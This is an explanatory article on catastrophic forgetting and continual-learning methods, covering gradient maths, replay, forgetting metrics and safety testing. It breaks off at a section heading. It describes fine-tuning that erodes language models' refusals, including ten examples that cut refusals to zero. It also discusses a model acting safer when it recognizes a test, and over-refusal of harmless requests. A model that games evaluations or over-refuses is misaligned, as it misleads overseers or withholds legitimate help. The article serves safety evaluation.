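# Continual-learning methods that protect earlier training from being overwritten

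## How later training overwrites earlier training

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier learning when a neural network trains on new data. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning aimed at preventing it, so that a network can learn a series of tasks and still perform the first. Cognitive psychologists described the problem in small networks at the end of the 1980s. Forgetting matters for language models because developers train them in stages and many users then train them further. Each later stage has to preserve what the model learned earlier, including the habit of refusing dangerous requests.

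### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input into an output, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. Training needs a loss, a number for how wrong the outputs are on some set of examples. It also needs a gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

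$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new examples, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The rule doesn't include the old examples, so it doesn't account for a step that makes the model's answers to them worse.

Suppose a model has two weights. It multiplies its first input by $w_1$ and its second by $w_2$, then adds the results. Earlier training left both weights at 1, so the input (1, 1) gives the correct answer, 2. The model is then trained on a single new example, the input (1, 0), for which it gives 1 but should give 3. Because the second input is zero, $w_2$ has no effect on this error, and training raises only $w_1$ until it reaches 3. The model now gets the new example right, but it gives 4 for the old input. Training that alternated between the two examples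 would reach weights that satisfy both ($w_1 = 3$, $w_2 = -1$), but training on the new example alone never does because it leaves $w_2$ at 1.

Large networks usually have far more room for a solution that works for both tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that many settings of the weights perform a task equally well, so a good setting for a new task probably lies close to the old one. Training on the new task alone can still miss that setting and ruin performance on the old task. Training on a mix of old and new data avoids this, but requires keeping the old data, and the amount stored grows with the number of tasks.

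How much a single step harms the old task depends on two things. Write $g$ for the gradient of the new loss and $H$ for the curvature of the old one. For a small step,

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2} \, g^\top H g$$

The first term compares the two gradients. Learning the new task improves performance on the old one where the gradients agree and harms it where they oppose each other. After thorough training on the old task, though, the old gradient is close to zero, so the first term nearly vanishes and the curvature term remains. The network is then at the bottom of a valley in the old loss, and any step off the valley floor raises that loss.

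### From addition tables to Atari games

In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the first decade of research, French (1999) credits McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) with bringing the problem to notice. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two. Within one to five learning trials on the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network answered none of the old sums correctly.

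People forget less abruptly than networks. In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a similar task and again saw it abruptly lose what it had learned first. Ratcliff found the same across networks of several types and sizes.

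Researchers had always known that new learning would disturb old learning in such networks, but the disruption was worse than they had expected. French's explanation begins with the network's use of a single set of weights for every answer. Sharing weights lets a network generalize to inputs it has never met, but it also means that a change made for one answer alters the others. The old loss also rises sharply in places, so a small change in the weights can ruin earlier learning. Several early remedies reduced forgetting by making the network's internal patterns overlap less, though in some cases the network then generalized less well.

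Every learning system faces some version of the conflict between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to keep old ones. The literature calls this the stability–plasticity problem. A lookup table is perfectly stable because adding an entry doesn't change the others, but it has no answer for an input that isn't in the table. An ordinary neural network can respond to inputs it hasn't seen, but new training can overwrite what it learned earlier. Freezing all its weights would prevent forgetting but also stop learning, so a method has to be judged on both how well it preserves earlier learning and how well it lets the network learn new things.

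French also reports that pretraining can prevent catastrophic interference. McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain, and later learning in that domain caused none, presumably because the new items resembled the earlier samples. Language also has many regularities, and a language model is trained on a great deal of it before fine-tuning, so one might expect large models to avoid the interference seen in the addition network.

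Size alone does not prevent a network from forgetting earlier tasks when its tasks differ. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a deep network on ten Atari video games in turn, returning to games several times. Each game added at most one point to the total score, for play at human level or better. With plain gradient descent, the total stayed below one, and the network never learned to play more than one game at a time.

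### How developers build a language model

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training begins from random weights, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, and each later stage starts from the weights the previous stage left. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), divides training into pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment.

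Pretraining runs over a huge collection of text, with the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

which is low when the model gives high probability to each token $w_t$ that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Instruction training applies the same kind of loss to pairs of a request and a good response. Alignment training then uses human preferences between responses. One common version first trains a separate model to score responses and then rewards the language model for high scores; another directly raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Refusals of harmful requests come from these last two stages, both through written examples of refusal and through preferences.

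The later stages of training mostly steer what the model learned in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts and training favours the successful ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, says that it can reshape the attempts a model already makes but cannot reinforce one that the model never makes.

A current model goes through a longer sequence of training stages, and each change of data is a milder version of the switch from the ones to the twos. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) trained its largest model, with about 379 billion weights, on 15.1 trillion tokens of general text and then on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. The team next trained five separate copies by reinforcement learning, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and merged their weights into one model.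 A last stage of supervised training on demonstrations used another 330 billion tokens. The team tested for regressions throughout, but its outline of the process lists the safety check at the end.

A company that adopts a finished model often fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as the company's support conversations or a collection of maths problems. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model.

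LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, for each chosen layer. The layer's weight matrix $W_0$ becomes $W_0 + BA$. With the example sizes in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), where $W_0$ is 4,096 × 4,096, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports training up to 10,000 times fewer numbers across a whole model.

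The frozen weights are safe in LoRA, but the behaviour is not, since the output depends on the sum.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether training data has to be harmful to undo a model's safety training. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction-following datasets for a single pass, using the officially recommended settings for Llama. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 prohibited categories, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

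After training on Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday instructions, the share of responses with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly, a second text collection, had a similar but smaller effect. Deliberate attacks did far more damage, with 100 openly harmful examples raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's share above 90%, but customers who trained on harmless data had no reason to look for damage. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more affected than others, so a test on a few categories could have missed much of the damage.

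Later work confirms on newer models that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it complied with, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in two models after LoRA training on school maths problems.

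Qi and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning weakens refusal through catastrophic forgetting of the safety training or through a tension between being helpful and being harmless, in which practice in answering everything erodes the habit of declining. Guo and colleagues found some evidence that little is erased. In their fine-tuned model, the internal signal for refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but a stronger signal for compliance overtook it. Copying the original model's final-layer activity into the fine-tuned model at the point where the response begins restored 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusal. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate to zero.

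Damage to the addition networks also often seemed shallow. Hetherington and Seidenberg showed that a network that seemed to have lost its old answers could often relearn them very quickly, although later studies found deeper loss in some cases. For language models, the evidence for shallow damage comes from two model families, at seven or eight billion weights, so it should not be assumed to hold for all models. Even if the damage is shallow, the damaged model still answers harmful requests.

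Picking new data whose gradients do not oppose the old behaviour only partly protects that behaviour. When Guo and colleagues chose the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety by one measure, the attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of why. They measure the loss of a trained behaviour by KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution, here a model's predictions, lies from another:

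$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the old model $P$ and the new model $Q$ agree exactly, and it grows as $Q$ assigns less probability to responses that were likely under $P$. It is not symmetric, so swapping the two models generally gives a different number.

Their argument assumes that safety depends strongly on a few directions in weight space and hardly at all on the rest. The first steps of training on an unrelated task may not move the weights along those directions at all. But the curvature of the new loss changes its gradient as the weights move, which can turn the path towards the sensitive directions. The distance travelled along them then grows with the square of training time $t$. Near the old optimum, the damage grows with the square of that distance, as in the curvature term above, and therefore with $t^4$. The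 damage barely grows at first and then rises steeply, which would explain why a check on the first steps can look reassuring.

The proof covers early training and assumes, for simplicity, that the model starts out optimal for the behaviour in question. It also assumes that the bending occurs, so it does not apply to tasks whose curvature does not push towards the sensitive directions. The paper's broader claim that fragility is intrinsic to gradient descent therefore goes further than the proof.

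### What a method can hold in place

Each family of protective methods uses the earlier data, weights or outputs to constrain new training. Replay mixes old examples, or examples the model generates itself, into the new training. Penalties on weight change, of which elastic weight consolidation is the best known, add a term to the loss that discourages moving weights away from their earlier values. Output matching penalizes the new model when its predictions differ from the earlier model's. Parameter isolation keeps old and new learning in different weights, so new training cannot alter the old weights.

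Output matching is based on distillation, which trains one model to match another's outputs. Distillation was first used to transfer what a large network had learned to a smaller one, according to McCaffary's *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). In continual learning, the network is trained to match the outputs of a snapshot of itself from before the new training. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a penalty on the KL divergence between the network and its snapshot as a particularly simple form of output matching, because it compares only their output probabilities and not their internal layers.

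All four can serve to protect a skill, a body of facts or a habit of refusal. Whether they can protect a goal depends on the definition of "goal", which here means a disposition that training put into the weights and that shows in behaviour across many situations. Developers also write down their intentions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses the document in training, but it warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect it. It adds that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects, so a model taught always to recommend professional help, even where that does not serve the person, might generalize to caring more about covering itself than about the person's needs.

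Further training would change a model's weights even if Anthropic locked the file that contains the constitution. A disposition the model learned from the constitution shares those weights with everything else the model does, and engineers don't currently know of a separate location they could make read-only to protect it. Anyone who wants to preserve the disposition has to specify which behaviour, in which situations, would show that it has been preserved.

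## Stating what must be kept and measuring its loss

To test whether a model has kept a behaviour, developers need to specify a set of prompts, a rule for scoring the responses and the largest acceptable loss. A company that fine-tunes a support assistant might require it to refuse at least 95% of a fixed set of harmful requests and to answer at least 98% of a set of harmless ones that sound similar. It would run both tests before training and after each round of further training. The test prompts have to stay out of the training data, since a model can score well on prompts it has memorized and still fail on new ones.

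### A table of scores by task and round

When a model learns several tasks in turn, a table shows what each round did to every task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ once the model has finished training on task $i$. Here are invented results for three tasks, in percent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
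| After training on task 1 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| After training on task 2 | 85 | 90 | 15 |
| After training on task 3 | 70 | 75 | 95 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, here (70 + 75 + 95) / 3 = 80. It gives no sign of forgetting, because a model that scored 80 on all three tasks would have the same average. Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final score with its score just after the model learned it:

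$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left( R_{T,i} - R_{i,i} \right)$$

The score on task 1 fell from 80 to 70 and the score on task 2 fell from 90 to 75, so backward transfer is (−10 − 15) / 2 = −12.5 points. A positive value would mean that later training had improved performance on the earlier tasks.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define forgetting as the drop from a task's best past score:

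$$f_j = \max_{l < T} R_{l,j} - R_{T,j}$$

Task 1 reached 85 after the second round, so its forgetting is 15 points, but its loss measured by backward transfer is only 10. Task 2 also lost 15 points, so average forgetting is 15 points.

Measuring whether the model can still learn requires a third number, which Chaudhry and colleagues call intransigence. They train a reference model on the data from all the tasks together, then subtract the sequential model's score on the newest task from the reference model's. If the reference model scored 97 on task 3 and the sequential model scored 95, intransigence would be 2 points.

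When one particular behaviour must be kept, its own score matters more than any average, because a gain on task 3 can hide a loss on task 1 in the average. Task order can also change the results, and *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers all six orders of its three tasks.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Safety tests usually report the attack success rate, where a lower score is safer. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that a model that refused every request would score perfectly but be useless. Safety tests therefore also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that the model refuses.

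In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on maths problems, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. After ordinary fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 76.7% of the time and the model refused 1.3% of harmless prompts. A defence called Lisa cut attack success to 1.8% but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 18.0%. A form of output matching had a slightly higher attack success rate than Lisa, at 2.7%, but led to refusals of only 3.0% of harmless prompts. Judged by attack success alone, Lisa would have looked like the better choice at this level of contamination.

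Comparing models also requires measuring both over-refusal and harmful compliance. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports almost no correlation between the two across 21 models (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B complied with 0.30% of harmful requests and refused 11.12% of harmless ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both, at 0.16% and 0.80%.

Both rates depend on how the tester recognizes a refusal. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) uses a common shortcut, counting any response that contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" as a refusal. This check is easy to run, but it counts an apology followed by full instructions as safe and a string of nonsense as a successful attack. The paper also reports a harmfulness score from 1 to 5 given by another language model. Model judges make mistakes too. In one of Fraser and colleagues' tests, a small Llama model was asked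 for political insults to use at a family dinner and produced a harmless sentence about the economy, but the judge recorded that it had fulfilled the request.

### How small a loss a test can detect

A test samples from all the requests a model might receive, so its result carries sampling error. If the true attack success rate is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent prompts, the standard error is

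$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 240 prompts and a true rate of 5.8%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. The model would comply with about 14 of the 240 requests on average, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 7 to 21. Comparing two rounds combines the errors of both tests. With fresh prompts each time, the difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so a change has to exceed roughly 4 points to stand out from chance. Such a test would usually miss a loss of one point per round. Detecting a loss that small four times out of five would take about 9,000 prompts in each round.

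Reusing the same prompts helps because an unusually hard prompt then affects both scores. Only the prompts on which the model's behaviour changed count as evidence of a difference. Even if every change went from refusal to compliance, reaching the usual 5% significance level would take six changes out of 240 prompts, a rise of 2.5 points. A one-point loss is only two or three prompts, too few to reach significance.

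Small losses may add up over many rounds, so it helps to compare each new model with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor. A one-point drop might be too small to detect in any single round, but after ten such rounds the total drop from the original score would be clear. The forgetting formula can overstate losses, because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. After ten tests with fresh prompts and a standard error of 1.5 points, the best score would on average be about 2.3 points above the true one, and the formula would show that much forgetting in a model that had not changed.

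Training is itself partly random. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They tested every model on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion weights complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. Anyone comparing two protective methods therefore needs several training runs of each, because a difference between single runs may come from the seed rather than the method. Someone deciding whether to release one finished model can ignore this variation, since the test covers the exact weights that will be used.

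That person still has to test the model repeatedly if it chooses its words with some randomness, as most deployed models do. One fine-tuned model in the same study rebuked the user for a racist request on one attempt and fulfilled the request on another.

### Lost knowledge and lost access

When a model's score falls, it no longer gives the right responses, but its weights may still hold what it learned. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call this spurious forgetting in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They tested for it with invented biographies, so they knew exactly which facts the model had seen. The model learned facts about 100,000 people and then learned to answer questions about them. When it began learning about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

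To test whether the model had lost the old facts, they briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The two halves didn't overlap, so the retraining could not have supplied those answers. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%, and to 96% even when the retraining came at the end of training on the new people.

Their safety experiment followed the same pattern. Ten examples that taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to adopt an obedient identity cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Ten more examples, pairing harmful requests with refusals written by the original model, brought it back to about 99%. This resembles the quick recovery that Guo and colleagues found, but it is weaker evidence of stored learning than the biographies are, because declining harmful requests is close to a single rule, which ten examples might teach afresh. Giving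 the same ten refusal examples to a model without safety training would help to settle this. If that model improved much less, the recovered model must have kept something from its earlier training.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced how facts can become inaccessible and then return. They trained a small language model on two sets of invented people, A and B, with each set's answers drawn from a different half of the possible answers. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed early on. It partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

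The questions all have a similar form, so training on the new ones at first shifts the model's internal state in the same direction for every question, towards B's half of the answers. The network rescales its internal state to a fixed size, so a large shared shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, and training partly reverses it.

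To test this, Palit and colleagues looked at the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. They split the change for each old fact $a$ into an average over all the old facts of the same type and a remainder specific to that fact:

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

Subtracting the shared part $c(t)$ removed the collapse entirely and left only the slow decline.

The pretrained model OLMo 2 1B showed a similar collapse. Its recall of old facts partly recovered on its own when the new facts were arbitrary, but never when they were about real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer, because the shared shift remained useful for the new answers. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. OLMo is the only pretrained model in the study, so other models may recover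 less.

A score taken at the lowest point of the collapse therefore exaggerates the model's permanent loss. Testing at several points during training, and then briefly retraining a copy of the model, gives a better idea of whether repair will take a few examples or a return to the old data. The release decision should still rest on the score before this retraining, because users get the unrepaired model.

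### Answers that become less stable

A model's average answer can stay the same while its individual answers become erratic. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) studied four models from OpenAI and the Qwen family before and after fine-tuning on code. One version of each model was trained on insecure code, which is known to cause broad misbehaviour, and a control version was trained on secure code. Each model played 100 characters and, in each role, rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times per statement. They measured robustness as the inverse of the average standard deviation across those repeated answers.

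The consistency of repeated answers fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but also by 60% after training on secure code. A 60% fall means that the typical spread of those answers grew to 2.5 times its earlier size. After training on secure code, most of the answers that varied moved by only one point on the scale, whereas training on insecure code more often produced larger swings.

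Standard tests could easily miss this. GPT-4.1's average alignment score on open-ended questions was 93.3 out of 100 before training on secure code and 93.6 afterwards. Even training on insecure code caused no detectable loss on a general knowledge test in any of the four models. The result concerns characters the models were playing, so it doesn't show that their default values became unstable. But it is a reason to ask the same question many times before and after training, and to compare the spread of the answers as well as their mean.

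### The Goal Drift Index

Researchers use "goal drift" for more than one problem. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing pressures. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model they tested drifted to some degree. This drift builds up within one long session. Starting a new session with the original instructions clears it, but doesn't clear drift caused by training, which stays in the weights.

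Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose an index to monitor a model that repeatedly improves its own work. It compares the current response with the model's first response to the same task:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{semantic}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{lexical}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structural}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distributional}}$$

The semantic term measures the distance between numerical summaries of the two responses' meaning, and the lexical term compares how often each word occurs. The structural term covers features such as length, lists and code blocks. The distributional term measures how far the model's recent responses, as a group, have moved from the baseline responses. The weights and the alarm threshold of 0.44 come from a small calibration set in which people labelled responses that had drifted substantially.

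The experiment used Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks, split equally among programming, school maths and truthful question answering, with up to 20 cycles for each. Scores rose by 18.3% on programming, 16.8% on maths and 3.8% on truthfulness. The average index in each area was between 0.32 and 0.36, below the threshold.

These results provide little evidence about whether a goal survives retraining. The published procedure gives the model a new prompt in each cycle and describes no change to its weights. The index also measures distance from earlier outputs regardless of the cause. Replacing a wrong program with a correct one or doubling the length of an answer raises it, while deleting the word "never" from a safety instruction might barely change it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model is misaligned, the index measures drift from misaligned behaviour.

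The averages also can't show that the safeguards worked, because the experiment had no comparison group without them. The procedure stops a task when the index crosses the threshold, which by itself helps keep the average low. The paper also gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%; its count of 173 out of 189 matches the higher figure. Engineers could still use the index as a quick way to flag responses to read, but to judge whether a goal has survived, they need to test the choices it is supposed to govern.

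### When a model recognizes a test

Every measure described so far relies on the model's outputs during a test, and a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere. Suppose it recognizes a share $r$ of the test prompts. If it complies with harmful requests at rate $a_{\text{seen}}$ when it recognizes the test and $a_{\text{unseen}}$ when it doesn't, the measured attack success rate is

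$$r\,a_{\text{seen}} + (1-r)\,a_{\text{unseen}}$$

A model might comply with 10% of harmful requests in ordinary use and with none when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a fifth of the test prompts, the test measures 8% compliance. If a round of training raises that share to nine-tenths, the test measures 1%. The model then appears much safer, although nothing has changed for users. Adding prompts narrows the error bar but doesn't remove this bias.

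The same problem affects measurements of over-refusal, the stability of repeated answers and the Goal Drift Index. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a system designed to evade their detector might succeed. Comparing results from before and after further training cancels the effect only if recognition and its influence on behaviour stay constant, and the training can change both.

One partial check for whether a model recognizes a test is to run two versions with equally harmful requests, one in a familiar benchmark format and one that looks like ordinary use. If the model behaves better on the benchmark version, recognition is a likely cause. Equal scores are less informative, because the model might recognize both versions as tests.

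## Replaying old data during new training

Replay, also known as experience replay, adds a second term to the training loss, computed on old examples or a substitute for them.

### Setting up the buffer and the loss

The first choice is what to put in the buffer, the collection of old examples available for replay. It can hold all the earlier training data, a sample of it, or text the model generates. Like the rest of the training data, it must not include the test prompts.

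The developer then chooses what share of each training batch comes from the buffer. With a share of 25%, a batch of 64 examples contains 16 old ones and 48 new ones. Each gradient step therefore responds to both kinds at once. The combined loss is

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{replay}}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the average loss on the new examples and $L_{\text{replay}}$ is the average loss on the examples from the buffer. The number $\lambda$ sets how much an error on old material counts, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary fine-tuning. Many developers simply average one loss over the whole mixed batch. If $\alpha$ is the share of old examples, this gives

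$$(1-\alpha) \, L_{\text{new}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{replay}}$$

which, apart from its overall scale, is the combined loss with $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. A share of 25% corresponds to $\lambda = 1/3$ and a share of 50% to $\lambda = 1$. Computing the two averages separately lets the developer change $\lambda$ without changing the share.

In the two-weight model described earlier, training with any positive $\lambda$ ends at the weights that fit both examples. The value of $\lambda$ affects the result only if training stops early or if no setting of the weights fits both examples.

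Replay increases computing time. If the model still has to see all the new data and old data makes up a share $\alpha$ of the training mix, the total amount of training grows by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 1.33 for a 25% share and 2 for a 50% share.

### Replay in continued pretraining

Continued pretraining trains a finished base model on a large amount of new text, often far more than fine-tuning uses, so the model has more opportunity to forget. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 99 million and 6 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of English, then 100 billion of French, then 100 billion of German. The buffer kept all the earlier text on disk, and old text made up 0%, 25% or 50% of the training text.

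This table shows each model's loss on English just after the English stage and again after German. Lower is better.

| Model size | No replay | 25% replay | 50% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 3.60 → 4.70 | 3.20 → 4.03 | 3.00 → 3.60 |
| 560 million | 3.30 → 4.20 | 2.90 → 3.53 | 2.55 → 3.12 |
| 1 billion | 3.00 → 3.70 | 2.50 → 2.78 | 2.30 → 2.50 |
| 6 billion | 1.90 → 2.00 | 1.20 → 1.30 | 1.10 → 1.17 |

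Replay reduced forgetting in the model with 1 billion weights. During French training, its English loss rose by 0.70 without replay, by 0.28 with a 25% replay share and by 0.20 with a 50% share. But the final losses overstate the protection, because the models with replay were already better at English before French training began. This is probably because the published procedure also replays data from the buffer during the English stage, which adds extra English training. At 6 billion weights, English loss rose by 0.10 both without replay and with a 25% share, so the entire difference in final scores existed before the French stage.

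Replay's effect on learning German differed between models. In the model with 1 billion weights, replay raised the final German loss from 2.00 to 2.22 with a 25% share and 2.33 with a 50% share. In the largest model, replay lowered the loss from 1.10 to 0.90 and 0.80 at the same shares.

Because replay takes extra computation, Abbes and colleagues also compared it with using that computation to train a larger model. From curves fitted to their results, they concluded that adding a 25% share of old text helped more than increasing model size, but that going from 25% to 50% helped less than increasing model size.

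They combined replay with a technique called Reptile, which is meant to make the gradients of old and new data agree, so that learning one also helps the other. After every 500 batches, it moves the weights most of the way back to where they stood before those batches:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta_{\text{before}} + 0.1 \, (\theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}})$$

Earlier theoretical work showed that, for small learning rates, this approximately minimizes the usual loss minus a term that grows when the gradients of different batches point the same way.

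Reptile lowered the average final loss at all four model sizes, with and without replay, and added almost no computation. For the largest model with 25% replay, the average loss over the three languages fell from 1.08 to 0.91. Reptile also keeps the weights closer to their earlier values, which may account for some of the benefit.

### Choosing which examples to replay, and when

Fine-tuning projects often have room for only a small buffer, so the choice of examples could matter more. The usual method is reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far an equal chance of being in the buffer. *SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the examples that surprise the model most, as measured by its average loss per token, which is also what pretraining minimizes. The reasoning is that examples the model predicts badly are easier to forget and have larger gradients,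 so a few of them carry more information about the old task.

In one experiment, T5, an older language model, learned 15 language tasks in turn, with about 2% of the data kept for replay. Average accuracy after the last task was 72.1% with surprise-based selection and 69.1% with reservoir sampling. Training on all the tasks together, which is usually treated as the upper limit, gave 76.3%.

Surprise seems to account for only a small part of that three-point advantage. The surprise buffer held an equal number of examples from each task, which the reservoir did not guarantee. Hazard and colleagues therefore tested a random buffer that also held equal numbers per task and was updated after each task ended. With 300 stored examples and one old example for every two new ones, the reservoir scored 71.0%, the balanced random buffer 73.4%, and a surprise buffer updated at the same point 74.2%.

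Selecting examples by surprise helped somewhat more when replay was scarce. With one old example for every 16 new ones, it scored 68.4%, compared with 66.6% for the balanced random buffer. But with only 150 stored examples, random selection did slightly better, at 71.5% to 71.4%. The paper also cites two earlier studies that found surprise selection performed poorly. Balancing the buffer is a safer first step than ranking examples by surprise, especially since an example can be surprising because its label is wrong.

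Replaying general text can protect general knowledge without any examples from the tasks. In *GeRe*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replayed 1,000 random texts from a public pretraining collection while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 15 tasks. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 66.5% before fine-tuning to 38.3% without replay and 50.5% with it. Replay raised average accuracy on the 15 tasks only from 37.5% to 39.3%, so with an ordinary replay loss the general texts did little to preserve performance on the tasks. Matching the model's internal activity on the same texts worked much better.

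Guaranteeing four old texts in every batch of 64, instead of shuffling them in at random, raised the MMLU score to 55.6% in full fine-tuning but lowered it from 58.7% to 56.5% with LoRA. A guaranteed share should matter more when the new dataset is large, because if 1,000 old texts were shuffled into a million examples, most batches would contain none of them.

Random text can help partly because it contains words missing from the new data. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different groups of weights during training to see where forgetting happened. It was concentrated in the output embeddings (the weights that turn the model's internal state into a score for each token) of tokens that rarely occurred in the new text. Their one-line change to the training algorithm removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings; the eighth was unstable. Combined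 with replay, the change removed 80% of the forgetting in a Qwen model that was learning Korean. A replay buffer with a broad vocabulary may therefore protect more than one of the same size with a narrow vocabulary.

The timing of replay can matter as well. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, schedule it by how far the weights have moved, because the same number of training steps can change a model a lot or a little. They add up the length of every step since the current task began:

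$$\tau_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \lVert \theta_i - \theta_{i-1} \rVert$$

The distance the weights move in the first 24 steps counts as one "day". Replay happens on days 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and so on, a pattern borrowed from research on human memory. It is frequent at first, when the weights move quickly, and becomes rarer as they slow down.

With the same amount of replay, this schedule scored 42.5 on a set of 15 language tasks, compared with 40.9 for even spacing and 37.2 for replay that became more frequent over time. Counting days in training steps instead of distance gave 41.3. These comparisons used one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and one task order. Each replay session also applied a penalty for moving away from the earlier weights, so changing the schedule also changed the timing of the penalty. Mixing old data into every batch avoids the need for a schedule but requires more replay.

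### A model that generates its own replay data

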